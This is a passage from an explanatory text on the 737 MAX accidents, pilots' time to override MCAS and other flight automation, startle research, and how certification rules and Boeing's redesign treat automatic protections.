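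The crew raised the flaps, and the autopilot disconnected again at 08:39:55. Five seconds later, MCAS trimmed the nose down for nine seconds, which moved the stabilizer from 4.6 to 2.1 units. The captain corrected briefly and recovered only 0.3 units. At 08:40:20, MCAS moved the stabilizer down again, to 0.4 units, and the pilots trimmed it back to 2.3.

At 08:40:35, 35 seconds after the first activation, the first officer called for the cutout switches, the captain agreed, and the first officer moved them. MCAS sent a third command six seconds later, but the stabilizer did not move. The Lion Air crew of 28 October had also used the switches, but this crew did so when the stabilizer was still more than two units below where it had started and the aircraft was accelerating.

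For the next two and a half minutes, both pilots pulled on their columns. The speed passed the MAX's limit of 340 knots and settled at around 365 to 375 knots on the first officer's display. The captain asked whether the trim was working, and the first officer tried the manual wheel and said it was not.

At 08:43:11 the stabilizer moved slightly nose-up in response to two brief inputs from the electric trim switches. This can only have happened if a pilot had turned the electric trim back on, which also restored power to MCAS. Five seconds after the inputs, MCAS trimmed the stabilizer nose-down from 2.3 units to 1.0. The nose dropped to about 40 degrees below the horizon, and the aircraft hit the ground at 08:43:44 at close to 500 knots. According to SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*, the crew were in the end unable to oppose MCAS with either the elevators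 or electric trim.

### Why the wheel would not turn

The trim wheels move the stabilizer through cables and a long screw at its front edge. To raise the aircraft's nose, the crew has to wind that edge down. The stabilizer pivots near its rear, and the elevators are attached behind the pivot. When the pilots pull back, the air pushes the raised elevators down, which levers the front of the stabilizer up, against the direction the crew is trying to wind it. The harder the crew pulls to hold the nose up, the harder the wheel is to turn.

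These air loads increase with the square of the speed, so they are about twice as large at 365 knots as at 250. The crew of Flight 302 faced both a large mistrim, which they could counter only by pulling hard, and a speed at which a pilot may be unable to turn the trim wheel at all.

Boeing's manuals for early versions of the 737 described a technique for winding the trim wheel under heavy load. The pilots relax their pull to reduce the load on the screw, wind the wheel quickly while the nose falls, then pull back again, and repeat this until the aircraft is in trim. Boeing had dropped the technique from later manuals. The aircraft also loses height each time, and Flight 302's trouble began close to the ground. The remaining option was to trim fully with the electric switches before cutting out the electric trim. After the Lion Air crash, Boeing sent airlines a procedure with a note that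 crews could do this, but did not make it a necessary step.

### Where the investigators disagree

The Ethiopian, US and French investigators agree that MCAS acted repeatedly on a false angle-of-attack reading. They disagree about why the reading was false and how much the crew contributed to the crash.

The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) attributes the sensor's failure to an electrical fault, which it links to defects in the aircraft's production. The aircraft was four months old, and its crews had reported intermittent electrical and flight control faults. The NTSB, which took part in the investigation, and the BEA, which read out the flight recorders, concluded instead that an object, most likely a bird, had struck the sensor's vane and broken it off.

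The flight recorder also showed that the vane's heater failed at about the moment the reading jumped. The heater is inside the vane, so losing the vane would break its circuit, but a wiring fault could also disable the heater. The timing suggests a bird strike, because the sensor worked until the aircraft was just off the runway, where bird strikes are common, and then the reading went to an extreme within a second or so. MCAS relied on one vane and would have acted on either fault, but the cause matters for other aircraft because a production defect could recur across the fleet.

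In assessing the crew's role, the Ethiopian investigators emphasised MCAS and the confusing alerts. Weeks after the crash, Ethiopia's transport minister had said that the pilots followed the manufacturer's procedures. The NTSB argued that the report should have named the crew's inadequate use of electric trim and thrust, together with MCAS, as part of the probable cause. It believed that a crew could have recovered by managing trim and thrust correctly. The BEA criticised the pilots' actions and teamwork, including in the period before MCAS first activated. The crew did not follow the procedure for unreliable airspeed, which calls for switching off the autopilot and automatic throttle and setting a moderate thrust.

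Ethiopia's government owns the airline, and the NTSB was commenting on a US aircraft that a US agency had certified, so both countries had an interest in the outcome. France had less at stake, so the BEA's agreement with the NTSB gives their criticism of the crew more weight. Reducing thrust would have kept the speed down, and at a lower speed the first officer might have been able to turn the wheel. But this criticism does not contradict the Ethiopian view of MCAS. The pilots would have had to deal with a stick shaker, disagreeing instruments and a stabilizer moving against them within 90 seconds of take-off, and the NTSB faulted Boeing for never testing how pilots respond to that combination.

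### What Boeing told the pilots

In principle, 737 MAX pilots could always overrule MCAS. Their trim switches interrupted it at once, the cutout switches disabled it for good, and neither took special force to use. Rogers's standard for Airbus was that a pilot must be able to overrule the automation. By that standard, the MAX did better than the A330, which has no approved way to switch off its protections.

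But a pilot has to know that something is moving the stabilizer before deciding to stop it. The trim wheels on a 737 routinely move on their own, because the speed trim system, which older versions also had, moves the stabilizer during manual flight as the speed changes. KNKT concluded that a crew unaware of MCAS could mistake its movements for speed trim. In training, a runaway stabilizer keeps moving, but MCAS stopped each time the pilot trimmed, so the captain of Flight 610 had no continuous movement to notice.

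Boeing had decided to keep MCAS out of the pilots' manual. At a meeting in 2013, employees worried that describing it as a new function might bring "greater certification and training impact". They agreed to present it outside the company as an addition to speed trim. Boeing wanted pilots of the previous 737 to move to the MAX with a short course and no simulator session. On 30 March 2016, the morning the programme's leaders approved the stronger MCAS, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA to let the company remove it from the operations manual. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the redesign, and the committee could not establish whether the pilot did.

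Boeing denies concealing MCAS, and told the committee that its staff had identified the system by name to the FAA, foreign regulators and customers over many years. Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, testified that the training material should give pilots what they need to fly the aircraft, without teaching them every detail of its systems. That is reasonable for a system that crews never have to counteract, but Boeing's safety case relied on pilots to recognise a false MCAS activation and respond within about four seconds.

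After the Lion Air crash, Boeing sent operators a bulletin on 6 November 2018 describing the symptoms of a false angle of attack and the use of the cutout switches. The FAA made the procedure mandatory the next day. Neither document named MCAS, which Boeing explained to airlines in a separate message on 10 November. The first officer of Ethiopian Flight 302 called for the cutout switches within 35 seconds, which suggests that the warning had reached him. The pilots of Lion Air Flight 610 had received no such guidance. Their captain overrode MCAS 21 times in a row, and he could not have looked it up because Boeing had taken it out of the manual.

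## How fast can a crew take control back?

An override gives a pilot control only once the pilot has used it. The captain of Lion Air Flight 610 interrupted MCAS more than 20 times but never switched it off. To take over from automation, a pilot has to notice that something is wrong, diagnose it, choose a response, carry it out and wait for the aircraft to respond. An override can prevent harm only if

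$$t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{diagnose}} + t_{\text{choose}} + t_{\text{act}} + t_{\text{respond}} < T$$

where $T$ is the time between the start of the fault and the moment when nothing the crew does can prevent the harm. Certification guidance gives numbers for only part of the left-hand side.

### Where the time goes

How soon a pilot notices a fault depends on how the aircraft shows it. The FAA's *AC 25.1329-1C* (2014), which advises manufacturers on testing autopilot failures, separates hardovers, in which the automation suddenly drives a control towards its limit, from slowovers, in which the aircraft drifts off its path. A pilot feels a hardover almost at once, but in cruise a crew can miss a slow roll for a long time unless an alert sounds at a certain bank angle. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, which examined the 737 MAX's certification, adds in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control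 System* (2019) that automation can mask a fault and so delay when a pilot could notice it. The autopilot on China Airlines Flight 006 did this when it kept turning the control wheel to make up for the failed engine.

Diagnosis took longest on Lufthansa Flight 1829, where the crew and technicians on the ground needed most of an hour to find the frozen vanes. Some overrides let a pilot skip diagnosis. For example, a 777 pilot who feels unexpected resistance in the control column can pull harder without knowing the cause.

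The FAA hoped that 737 MAX crews could respond without first diagnosing an MCAS failure. After the Lion Air crash, the agency removed the name MCAS from its draft emergency directive. Its administrator, Stephen Dickson, told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that it was more important for a crew to recognise a runaway stabilizer and respond than to troubleshoot MCAS. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, disagreed. She wrote that the directive's long list of symptoms did not point clearly to MCAS, and that pilots saw something quite different from an ordinary runaway, which slowed their diagnosis. The Ethiopian Airlines crew's response partly supports both views. The first officer called for the cutout switches, as the directive prescribed, but not until 35 seconds after MCAS first activated.

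Choosing a response is harder when several procedures apply. On the MAX, a false angle of attack reading called for both the unreliable airspeed and runaway stabilizer procedures, and the Lion Air first officer spent his time on the airspeed checklist.

Carrying out the response can take longer than deciding on it. Trimming away a full MCAS activation takes longer than the activation, and using the hand wheel is slower still. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing's engineering simulator did not reproduce the forces on that wheel, so a pilot testing a response there could not have discovered how hard it might be to turn. The aircraft can also be slow to respond. On Qantas Flight 72, about two seconds passed before the aircraft responded to the captain's pull, and at Bilbao the A320's idling engines could not accelerate before the aircraft hit the runway.

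### The times that manufacturers could assume

The FAA's circular divides a failure test into recognition, reaction and recovery. Recognition should normally take at least one second. The test pilot then waits for a set time before starting to recover:

| Phase of flight | Delay after recognition |
|---|---|
| Climb, cruise, descent and holding | 3 seconds |
| Manoeuvring flight | 1 second |
| Approach | 1 second |
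| Final phase of landing, for example below 80 feet | None |

In a climb, recovery therefore starts no sooner than about four seconds after the failure. Boeing used the same four seconds for a stabilizer runaway, and it treated a false MCAS activation as a runaway. The circular's delays end when recovery begins, so they exclude the time needed to trim, move switches and wait for the aircraft to respond. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, however, describes the guidance as presuming that pilots will complete the procedure in four seconds. The circular also concerns autopilot failures, whereas MCAS acts only when the autopilot is off.

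The three-second delay dates back at least to the FAA's *AC 25.1329-1* (1965), which justifies it on the grounds that operating procedures required one pilot to monitor the autopilot at all times. The Joint Authorities Technical Review doubted that pilots still watch so closely, now that autopilots are more reliable and alerts are better. It could not tell what evidence supports the FAA's times. It also noted that a test pilot knows which failure is coming and how to respond, while an airline pilot on a routine flight expects no failure. Manufacturers have to justify a recognition time only if it is shorter than one second, so they have no reason under the guidance to look for a longer one.

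The studies the panel cited suggest that the response times allowed in the guidance are too short. In NASA research by Casner, Geven and Williams, published in 2013, working airline pilots took substantially longer, even when they expected the event. FAA studies of general aviation pilots, who fly mostly small private aircraft, recorded delays of many seconds and sometimes many minutes. The panel concluded that response time depends on the malfunction, the circumstances, the action required and the individual pilot. It recommended that manufacturers validate a response time for each failure, accounting for every alert that would accompany it, and that test pilots wait that full time before starting to recover.

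### Startle and surprise

Startle and surprise can both slow a pilot's response to an unexpected failure. Startle is a reflex that makes a person flinch and turn towards a sudden stimulus, such as the bang of a lightning strike. Surprise comes from a mismatch between what a person expects and what they perceive. Vlaskamp, Landman and colleagues write in *Airline Pilots' Perceived Operational Benefit of a Startle and Surprise Management Method* that surprise lasts longer than startle, and that a pilot who cannot resolve the mismatch may feel stress and lose track of the situation. *A Flight Simulator Study of the Impairment Effects of Startle on Pilots* links startle to a stress response that can get worse if the threat persists, as in an emergency. On the MAX, the stick shaker could startle a crew at lift-off, and the disagreeing displays then gave them a mismatch that they could not quickly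 resolve.

How much a startle impairs a pilot is less clear. Some experiments have found brief lapses in thinking afterward, while others have found little effect, or even better performance under a heavy mental load. *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance* (*Human Factors*, March 2026) treats startle and surprise as separate influences on how pilots process information in simulated emergencies.

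Regulators have also looked for training that would help. According to EASA's *Startle and Surprise Effect Management*, accident investigations show that unexpected, ambiguous or urgent situations can narrow pilots' attention and lead them to act too early or wrongly. EASA therefore funded a project, reported in 2018, by the Dutch aerospace research centre NLR and the flight academy of the airline KLM. Forty KLM pilots with different levels of experience, some short-haul and some long-haul, took a training session and then flew test scenarios in simulators, where researchers rated them with KLM's system for assessing pilots' behaviour. Van Middelaar ran a similar experiment, described in *Startle & Surprise Intervention Training*, with 24 Dutch airline pilots in a research simulator at Delft.

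Samples of this size can show whether training helps a typical pilot, but they provide little information about the slowest pilots, who matter most for certification. Even if every pilot in a sample of $n$ responds within some limit, up to about $3/n$ of all pilots could still be slower, by the usual statistical rule for events that never occur in a sample. That is 7.5% for 40 pilots and 12.5% for 24. The participants in the KLM experiment were also all volunteers, who may have been more interested in the subject than their colleagues.

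Techniques for recovering from surprise also take time. *Recovery from startle and surprise* reports a survey of 239 airline pilots about the "Reset Method", which they use in operations. They felt that it reduced stress and left them better prepared mentally. But one reason they gave for not using it was the urge to act quickly, and some found it hard to fit into upsets and emergency landings. A pause to think can shorten the diagnosis when a crew has minutes to spare, but a crew a few seconds from the ground has no time to pause.

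### What Boeing's MCAS tests left out

The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes how Boeing had pilots respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator. Boeing's engineers made the stabilizer move at the same rate and for the same length of time as MCAS would have. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column get heavier and saw the nose go down.

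A false angle-of-attack reading triggered MCAS on both accident flights. Such a reading also sets off the stick shaker and alerts for disagreeing speeds and altitudes. Boeing simulated none of these effects because, it told the investigators, its tests looked at how pilots respond to an unwanted MCAS activation, whatever the cause. The FAA's directive after the Lion Air crash listed nine possible signs of the fault, and only one, the growing force on the column, matches a cue that Boeing's pilots had in those tests.

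The omission mattered because Boeing's classification of the hazard depended on how pilots would respond. Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation in the normal flight envelope as "major", two steps below catastrophic, and lower ratings bring less demanding safety requirements. To justify this rating, Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise the movement, counter it with the ordinary controls without exceptional skill or strength, trim away the extra force immediately, and follow memorised procedures. Boeing made these assumptions for all its models, and they agreed with FAA guidance.

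The NTSB compared the assumptions with the two accident flights and the Lion Air flight the evening before. All three crews responded differently, and none started the runaway stabilizer procedure at the first nose-down movement. Research that the NTSB cites suggests this may be because competing alerts can use up a pilot's mental capacity and narrow attention, which delays the most urgent response or puts it in the wrong order. The NTSB therefore concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several alerts at once would affect the pilots. It argued that designers should limit the consequences of human error, but it did not find the pilots blameless.

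An FAA team had already warned in 1996 that secondary alerts could make it hard for crews to find the main failure. In 2002, the FAA and industry said in a joint study that manufacturers needed better ways to check how pilots would respond to failures. Tools for doing this were still not common in 2019.

The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA, which come down to four demands:

- Boeing should reassess the MAX with every alert that a failure could produce, and change the design, procedures or training where pilots might not respond as assumed.
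- Manufacturers of all other airliners certified in the US should do the same, and the FAA should alert foreign regulators to the problem.
- The FAA should develop methods for validating assumptions about pilots' responses, and write them into its rules and guidance.
- The FAA should set standards for systems that show crews which action is most urgent when several alerts sound together, and then require those systems on airliners.

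The proposed diagnostic systems would shorten the stages that took longest on the MAX flights, but they would rely on the same sensors that caused the trouble. On Flight 1829, a fault message pointed to the one vane that worked. A system that ranks the wrong action first could delay a crew more than a jumble of alerts would.

### The test pilot who took more than ten seconds

Years before MCAS entered service, Boeing had evidence that a pilot might respond too slowly to a stabilizer runaway. On 1 November 2012, a Boeing engineer emailed two test pilots about recent simulator trials of a runaway during a wind-up turn. One pilot, with a crewmate's help, recognised the problem and reacted in about four seconds. The other pilot, with less teamwork, took more than ten seconds to reach the cutout switch and found the condition "catastrophic".

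The engineer asked whether trained pilots who knew about MCAS would respond quickly enough for Boeing to rate the failure hazardous, one step below catastrophic. The alternative was to assume that "not all pilots will recognize it quickly enough" and design for a catastrophic failure. Boeing chose the hazardous rating for such turns. Six internal documents on MCAS, dated from July 2015 to June 2018, record that "a slow reaction time scenario (>10 seconds) found the failure to be catastrophic" because the pilot could not stop the aircraft from overspeeding. In the same documents, the hazardous rating depends on "pilot training to recognize the runaway". One is dated 30 March 2016, the day Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual.

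The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, which published the email's contents, found no sign that Boeing had told the FAA or airlines about the result. Boeing could find no record that it had shared the documents with the FAA. Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer, told committee staff that he learned of the result only while preparing for his 2020 interview with them. He said he had always known that a runaway would be catastrophic if the pilots did not intervene. The committee responded that this pilot had tried to intervene and failed.

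The committee describes the trial as a false MCAS activation, but the email describes a runaway. In 2012, MCAS could move the stabilizer only 0.6 degrees, which would take about two seconds at its later rate. Boeing's documents refer to runaways "to pilot reaction", which suggests that the stabilizer kept moving until the pilot stopped it. The trial may therefore have represented a worse failure than MCAS could then cause by itself. The 2016 redesign removed most of that difference, because a single activation could then run for more than nine seconds.

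The trial had only two pilots, so it could not show how common slow responses are. One slow pilot out of two is statistically compatible with a true share anywhere from about 1% to 99%. Even 1% would have been a problem for Boeing. With the earlier round figure of one wrong vane reading in 100,000 flight hours, if 1% of crews responded too slowly and each slow response caused a crash, there would be one crash in ten million hours. That is 100 times the limit for a failure that could destroy an airliner. This calculation overstates the risk of a single activation, since a slow response is less dangerous in an ordinary climb than in a wind-up turn. But the simulator trial used test pilots who were looking at a runaway, and airline crews would be less prepared.

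### How far MCAS moves the stabilizer in that time

After $t$ seconds without any response from the pilot, one MCAS activation has moved the stabilizer

$$\Delta i = \min(0.27\,t,\ 2.5)$$

degrees nose-down. The table uses the earlier round figure that one degree of elevator is worth half a degree of stabilizer, and a pilot's electric trim rate of 0.2 degrees a second.

| Time before the pilot responds | Stabilizer movement | Elevator needed to balance it | Electric trim needed to undo it |
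|---|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 0.8° | 1.6° | 4 seconds |
| 4 seconds | 1.1° | 2.2° | 5.4 seconds |
| 10 seconds | 2.5°, the limit for one activation | 5° | 12.5 seconds |

Boeing's demonstration that the MAX could recover from being out of trim covered only 0.6 degrees of stabilizer movement. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, the company got that figure by multiplying the rule's three seconds by the pilots' electric trim rate of 0.2 degrees a second. At MCAS's faster rate, the stabilizer moves about a third farther in three seconds, and a full activation moves it more than four times as far as the 0.6 degrees demonstrated.

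Both accident crews were in the bottom row. The first MCAS activation ran to completion on each flight, and the Ethiopian captain started trimming about three seconds after it ended, or 12 seconds after it began. Neither aircraft was lost at that point. A ten-second delay was so dangerous because MCAS activated repeatedly, and Boeing's engineers and test pilots had judged repeated activations "no worse than" a single one.

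### How long each crew had

The table orders the flights by $T$, the time from the start of the automation's action to the harm. Flight 1829 landed safely, so its $T$ is the time the aircraft would have taken to reach the ground from about 31,000 feet if it had kept descending at 4,000 feet a minute.

| Flight | How long the automation acted | Whether the pilots could counter it | Time before harm | What ended it |
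|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qantas 72, first pitch-down | About 2 s | No, the stick had no effect on pitch for 1.8 s | About 2 s | The false angle of attack passed |
| JetBlue 1230 | 4 to 5 s | The autopilot corrected it | Less than 5 s | The autopilot |
| Iberia A320 at Bilbao | A few seconds | Barely, the left elevator moved no more than 3° | About 5 s | The impact |
| Ethiopian 302 | In bursts over 3 min 44 s | Yes, with electric trim, until the crew cut it off | 3 min 44 s | The cutout switches after 35 s, until electric trim came back on |
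| Lufthansa 1829 | 55 min | Yes, with the stick more than two-thirds back | About 8 min | Turning off an air data unit |
| Lion Air 610 | In bursts over 9 min 21 s | Yes, with electric trim | 9 min 21 s | The impact |

On Flight 72, people were injured in about half the time that the FAA's guidance allows for a pilot to start recovering in cruise. No override is quick enough for faults this fast, so the designer has to keep the bad command from reaching the elevators or limit how far it can move them.

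At Bilbao, the crew would have had three seconds left after recognising the problem and reacting to it, based on the guidance's figures for an approach. Both pilots were already pulling back, so an override that worked through the stick would have taken almost no extra time, unlike a separate button.

The Qantas crew of December 2008, who had a procedure for their fault, took 28 seconds to shut off the false air data. That would have been fast enough on Flight 1829, but it was about 14 times as long as the crew of Flight 72 had.

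The two MAX crews had minutes to respond, so reaction speed alone does not explain the crashes. When the Ethiopian first officer moved the cutout switches, about 12 more seconds of electric trim would have returned the stabilizer to its starting position. The crew could have done this before using the switches, because MCAS stayed inactive while a pilot was trimming. The Joint Authorities Technical Review asked the FAA to ensure that the runaway stabilizer procedure stresses returning to trim with the electric switches, and to allow for crews who use the cutout switches too soon.

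On Lion Air Flight 610, the time the crew had to take back control depended on what the pilots did. The captain's trimming gave them time to look for the cause, but the first officer made shorter corrections, and that time ran out within a minute.

When a crew cannot hold the aircraft level, the time they have to take back control depends on their height. An aircraft descending at 4,000 feet a minute loses about 270 feet in 4 seconds, 670 feet in 10 and 1,900 feet in 28. Flight 1829 was at 31,000 feet, high enough to absorb any of these losses. From 1,000 feet at that rate, it would have hit the ground after 15 seconds, before a crew as quick as the one on the December 2008 Qantas flight could have reached the right switches.

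## What do certification rules require of automatic protection?

Certification rules require a manufacturer to show that a protection leaves the pilot enough room to manoeuvre, and that the more harm a failure of the protection could do, the rarer it is. They do not address whether a pilot must be able to exceed a limit. The US rule that comes closest to doing so is an operating rule, which governs pilots, not manufacturers.

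### What "final authority" means when software refuses a command

Federal rule 91.3 makes the pilot in command the final authority on the aircraft's operation. In an emergency that needs immediate action, the pilot may also deviate from any rule in part 91, the general operating rules, as far as the emergency requires (eCFR, *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*, June 2026 text). If the FAA then asks for a written report, the pilot must send one.

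The pilot's authority under 91.3 is over people and rules, so a pilot with an engine on fire can leave an assigned altitude without waiting for permission. Design standards for airliners are in part 25 of the same regulations, and 91.3 does not require a manufacturer to let a pilot's command reach the control surfaces. An A330 captain who needs 3 g to miss a mountain may legally command it, but the aircraft will limit the pull-up to 2.5 g, and neither the captain nor Airbus will have broken the rule.

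The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) similarly gives US airline captains full authority in the operation of the aircraft, "without limitation, over other crewmembers". The wording dates from 1964, more than two decades before the A320 entered service, and was meant to settle who commands the crew.

Section 25.672 of Part 25, as it stood when the FAA certified the A330 and the 737 MAX, required that pilots be able to make an initial response to certain failures of an automatic control system without exceptional skill or strength. They could do so by switching off the system or by overriding it with a normal movement of the controls, and the manufacturer needed to provide only one of these options. On Qantas Flight 72, the captain's stick could not override the false pitch-down, but a switch on the overhead panel would have prevented it. The rule did not ensure that pilots would know about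 a failure in time to respond.

Rogers thought a captain's legal authority should come with the practical power to overrule the automation. The FAA has not treated that authority, set out in 14 CFR 91.3, as an obstacle to hard limits. When it approved the A350's load factor limit, it wrote that it had "no regulatory or safety reason" to prevent the design (FAA, 2014).

### How regulators approved hard limits

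The FAA approved envelope protections through special conditions, which are extra safety standards for a single aircraft model. It issues them when a design has a "novel or unusual" feature that the existing rules do not cover. The conditions must provide a level of safety equivalent to that of the existing rules. Part 25 had no standards for a computer that blocks a pilot's command, because it was written for conventional aircraft.

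The FAA's *Special Conditions* (2006) for the Airbus A380 explains the gap in the rules on load factor. On a conventional aircraft, only the size and travel of the elevators limit the load factor a pilot can reach. Designers make the elevators powerful enough for the most demanding case, so over much of the envelope the elevators can produce more than the design limit load. Part 25 never required this extra capability, but some pilots had come to count on it to recover from upsets and avoid collisions. Airbus responded with its own research, which found that pilots rarely if ever used the extra g to avoid a collision, and that other features of its control system would have prevented most of the upsets in which pilots had exceeded the limit.

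The FAA did not rule on that argument. It called the load factor limit an "optional design feature" and set minimum values for it. The table compares the FAA's minimums for the A350 with the limits Airbus normally uses.

| Quantity | Least the FAA would accept | Airbus's usual limit |
|---|---|---|
| Load factor, flaps up | +2.5 g and −1 g | +2.5 g and −1 g |
| Load factor, flaps out | +2 g and 0 g | +2 g and 0 g |
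| Bank, flaps up | 66 degrees | 67 degrees |
| Bank, flaps out | 60 degrees | 67 degrees, or less where another protection acts first |
| Pitch | Enough for normal and emergency manoeuvres, with no figure | 30 degrees up, 15 degrees down |

These are minimums for what the pilot must be able to do. The load factor condition would have allowed Airbus to set its limit at 3 g or add the button that Rogers proposed. But the general conditions for the A380 were also meant to keep the structure within its limits, so a manufacturer that offered 3 g would probably have had to strengthen the aircraft or justify the extra load.

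The conditions allow exceptions where other protections act first. With the wings level, the aircraft may reach less than 2.5 g if the pilot can easily get the full value in a turn and the nose still comes up satisfactorily. The FAA's *Special Conditions* (2014) lets other limits reduce the available bank at extreme speeds or angles of attack, but never below 45 degrees. The nose-up limit must leave room to control speed in a steep climb after take-off, when a light aircraft with powerful engines needs the most pitch. The nose-down limit must not interfere with an emergency descent.

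### What the rules demand of stall protection

The FAA's *Special Conditions* (2024) for the A321neo XLR replaces the usual stall tests with requirements for the angle-of-attack limit. The pilot must not be able to stall the aircraft with any manoeuvre while the protection is working. The protection must also prevent stalls in windshear and in gusts at low speed, allow for ice on the wings, and work with any abnormal flap setting that a failure is likely to cause.

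The test pilot slows the aircraft by no more than 1 knot a second until the stick reaches its rear stop, holds it there until the aircraft settles, and then recovers. Airbus has to do this in straight flight and in 30-degree banked turns, at idle and at higher power. Outside icing conditions, the pilot must also repeat the test while slowing the aircraft as quickly as possible, but in icing the limit is 2 knots a second. Boeing asked the FAA to require 3 knots a second in icing, as the agency had for the A350. The FAA refused because the XLR derives from an earlier A321 that had met the lower figure.

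An aircraft that passes does not need a stall warning in normal operation. But after any failure of the protection that is not extremely improbable, the aircraft must have a conventional stall warning and acceptable handling near the stall. This is why an Airbus has a stall warning in alternate law that its pilots should never hear in normal law.

Automatic protection can also persuade regulators to relax another requirement. An airliner's structure must be sound up to its design dive speed, which must exceed its design cruise speed by a required margin. Airbus asked for a smaller margin on the A380 because its overspeed protection would not let a pilot dive as steeply as the rule assumes. The FAA agreed, provided that the protective systems failed no more than once in 1,000 flight hours. Boeing objected that the limit for the 777 had been once in 100,000. The FAA replied that the A380 alerted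 its crew to the failure and gave them a procedure to follow, and that Boeing had presented no such features for the 777. The A380's smaller margin therefore relies on software and on the crew's response if the software fails.

Other conditions cover what a pilot cannot feel through a sidestick. The A380 must make its crew aware when speed, thrust and height are all low. Fly-by-wire Airbuses must alert the crew when a control surface nears the end of its travel without a pilot commanding it, because the crew or autopilot could otherwise continue until they lost control.

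### Six general demands

Until 2023, the FAA wrote separate conditions for load factor, speed, and pitch and roll limits. FAA's *Special Conditions* (2023) replaced these for the A321neo XLR with a single set, based on recommendations from an advisory committee of industry and regulators. It contains six demands:

- Protections must not unduly limit manoeuvring, or interfere with manoeuvres required in normal and emergency operations.
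- The way each protection starts must suit the phase of flight and must not conflict with the pilot's ability to control the aircraft.
- If a gust or a sharp manoeuvre briefly carries the aircraft past a limit, the result must not be unsafe.
- Protections must not harm control in expected turbulence or impede an escape from windshear.
- Protections that act together must not combine badly or take priority in the wrong order.
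- If the aircraft is already far outside the envelope, protections must not hinder recovery.

Several of these demands address accidents that had already happened. At Bilbao, the A320 software activated stall protection during the flare, which would have been hard to reconcile with the second demand and perhaps the fourth, although Airbus could have argued that the gusts that night were beyond the "expected" level. The rules help only if somebody tests such a combination of wind and stick movement before the aircraft enters service.

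None of the six covers false data. On Flight 72, the protections responded as designed to the false angle of attack they received. The FAA handles such cases through its general rule on system safety, section 25.1309, which requires failures with worse effects to be rarer.

The Air Line Pilots Association, the union for which Rogers had written in favour of an override, was the only body to comment on the 2023 conditions, and it supported them. This does not necessarily mean the union had changed its position, since the conditions leave manufacturers free to provide an override.

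### Why MCAS had no conditions of its own

Boeing certified the 737 MAX as a changed version of a type the FAA first approved in 1967. Under the rules for changed products, a manufacturer has to meet current standards mainly in the areas it changes. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found in 2019 that this process did not adequately address the cumulative effect of many changes, how they interact, or what they demand of the crew. It recommended that regulators assess a changed aircraft as a whole.

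The panel also found that Boeing's certification documents did not treat MCAS as one complete function. Information about it was spread over many documents, which made it hard to check whether the aircraft complied. The FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess it independently, and had left much of the work to Boeing employees authorised to act on its behalf. The panel saw signs that some of those employees had come under undue pressure.

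The panel believed that if the FAA's technical staff had fully understood MCAS, they would probably have required an issue paper, a document that sets out how a manufacturer must deal with an unusual feature. This finding points to a lack of information more than a gap in the standards. The FAA already had a procedure for novel features and had used it on every fly-by-wire Airbus, but it had to recognise a feature as novel before applying it.

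The panel wanted manufacturers to remove hazards by design wherever they could, and to rely on warnings, procedures and training only for what remained. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA had done the reverse. It concluded that an average crew with no prior knowledge could work out the failure and deal with it, based on a single crew that had landed safely the evening before the crash with an extra pilot in the cockpit.

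### How Boeing changed MCAS

By the time the FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020, it required that safe flight no longer depend on how quickly the crew carries out an emergency procedure after any foreseeable failure of the stabilizer system. Boeing met this requirement with three changes to MCAS.

MCAS now compares both angle-of-attack vanes and does not act if their readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees. Boeing chose that figure to allow for sensor tolerances and real differences in airflow between the two sides of the nose. On both accident flights the readings differed by far more, so this check would have kept MCAS from starting. MCAS also uses the middle value of the available signals, to guard against a vane whose reading oscillates.

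**MCAS acts once for each high angle of attack.** It can start only when the angle rises past the threshold while the flaps are up and the autopilot is off. This condition would probably have protected the two accident flights even without the comparison, because their false readings were already high before the crews raised the flaps. Once MCAS has acted, it cannot start again until the angle has fallen well below the threshold. A pilot's trim input now pauses MCAS without resetting it. MCAS may then continue, but its movements in one event cannot total more than 2.5 degrees. When the angle falls, MCAS removes the trim it added, allowing for any trimming by the pilot.

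If the stabilizer passes a reference position, the computers now disable both MCAS and the speed trim system. That position leaves enough elevator travel for the pilots to manoeuvre with the control column alone, without trimming first or finding a switch.

The three changes cover different failures. Two vanes with the same error would pass the comparison, and so would a single vane that was wrong by less than 5.5 degrees. MCAS could then act when it should not, but only once, and the pilots could hold the aircraft by pulling back on the control column, even though pulling still does not stop MCAS.

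The comparison can switch MCAS off because the aircraft does not need it to stay in the air. The FAA had the stall tests flown with and without MCAS, and the aircraft's basic stall behaviour met the rules either way. Rejecting angle-of-attack data matters much more on an Airbus, which then loses its stall protection.

In its review, Boeing also found that a fault inside a flight control computer could move the stabilizer without a command. The fault was extremely remote, but the pilots would have had to react in time. Each of the two computers now checks the other's trim commands and can shut down a wrong one. Boeing also separated some of the wiring for the trim motor, made the alert for disagreeing vanes work on every MAX, and revised or added eight crew procedures. The FAA required Boeing to measure how hard the trim wheel is to turn and how much force pilots can apply to it. It also required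 special training for US airline pilots before they flew the aircraft again.

### What Europe wanted as well

The redesign kept a vane giving false readings from moving the stabilizer, but the same vane could still set off the stick shaker and make the two pilots' speed and altitude displays disagree. EASA reviewed the whole flight control system, not only MCAS, and allowed the MAX back into European service in January 2021 with further requirements.

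Its crews may silence a stick shaker by pulling a circuit breaker once they have established that the warning is false. The FAA's order did not include this step. Silencing a stall warning is risky if the crew has misjudged which side is wrong, but the shaker on the other side, which uses the other vane, still works.

EASA also temporarily barred crews from using the autopilot on certain satellite-guided approaches along narrow paths. Boeing agreed to develop a third source of angle-of-attack data, a calculated value that would help the computers identify which vane is wrong when the two disagree.

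### Law and rules since 2020

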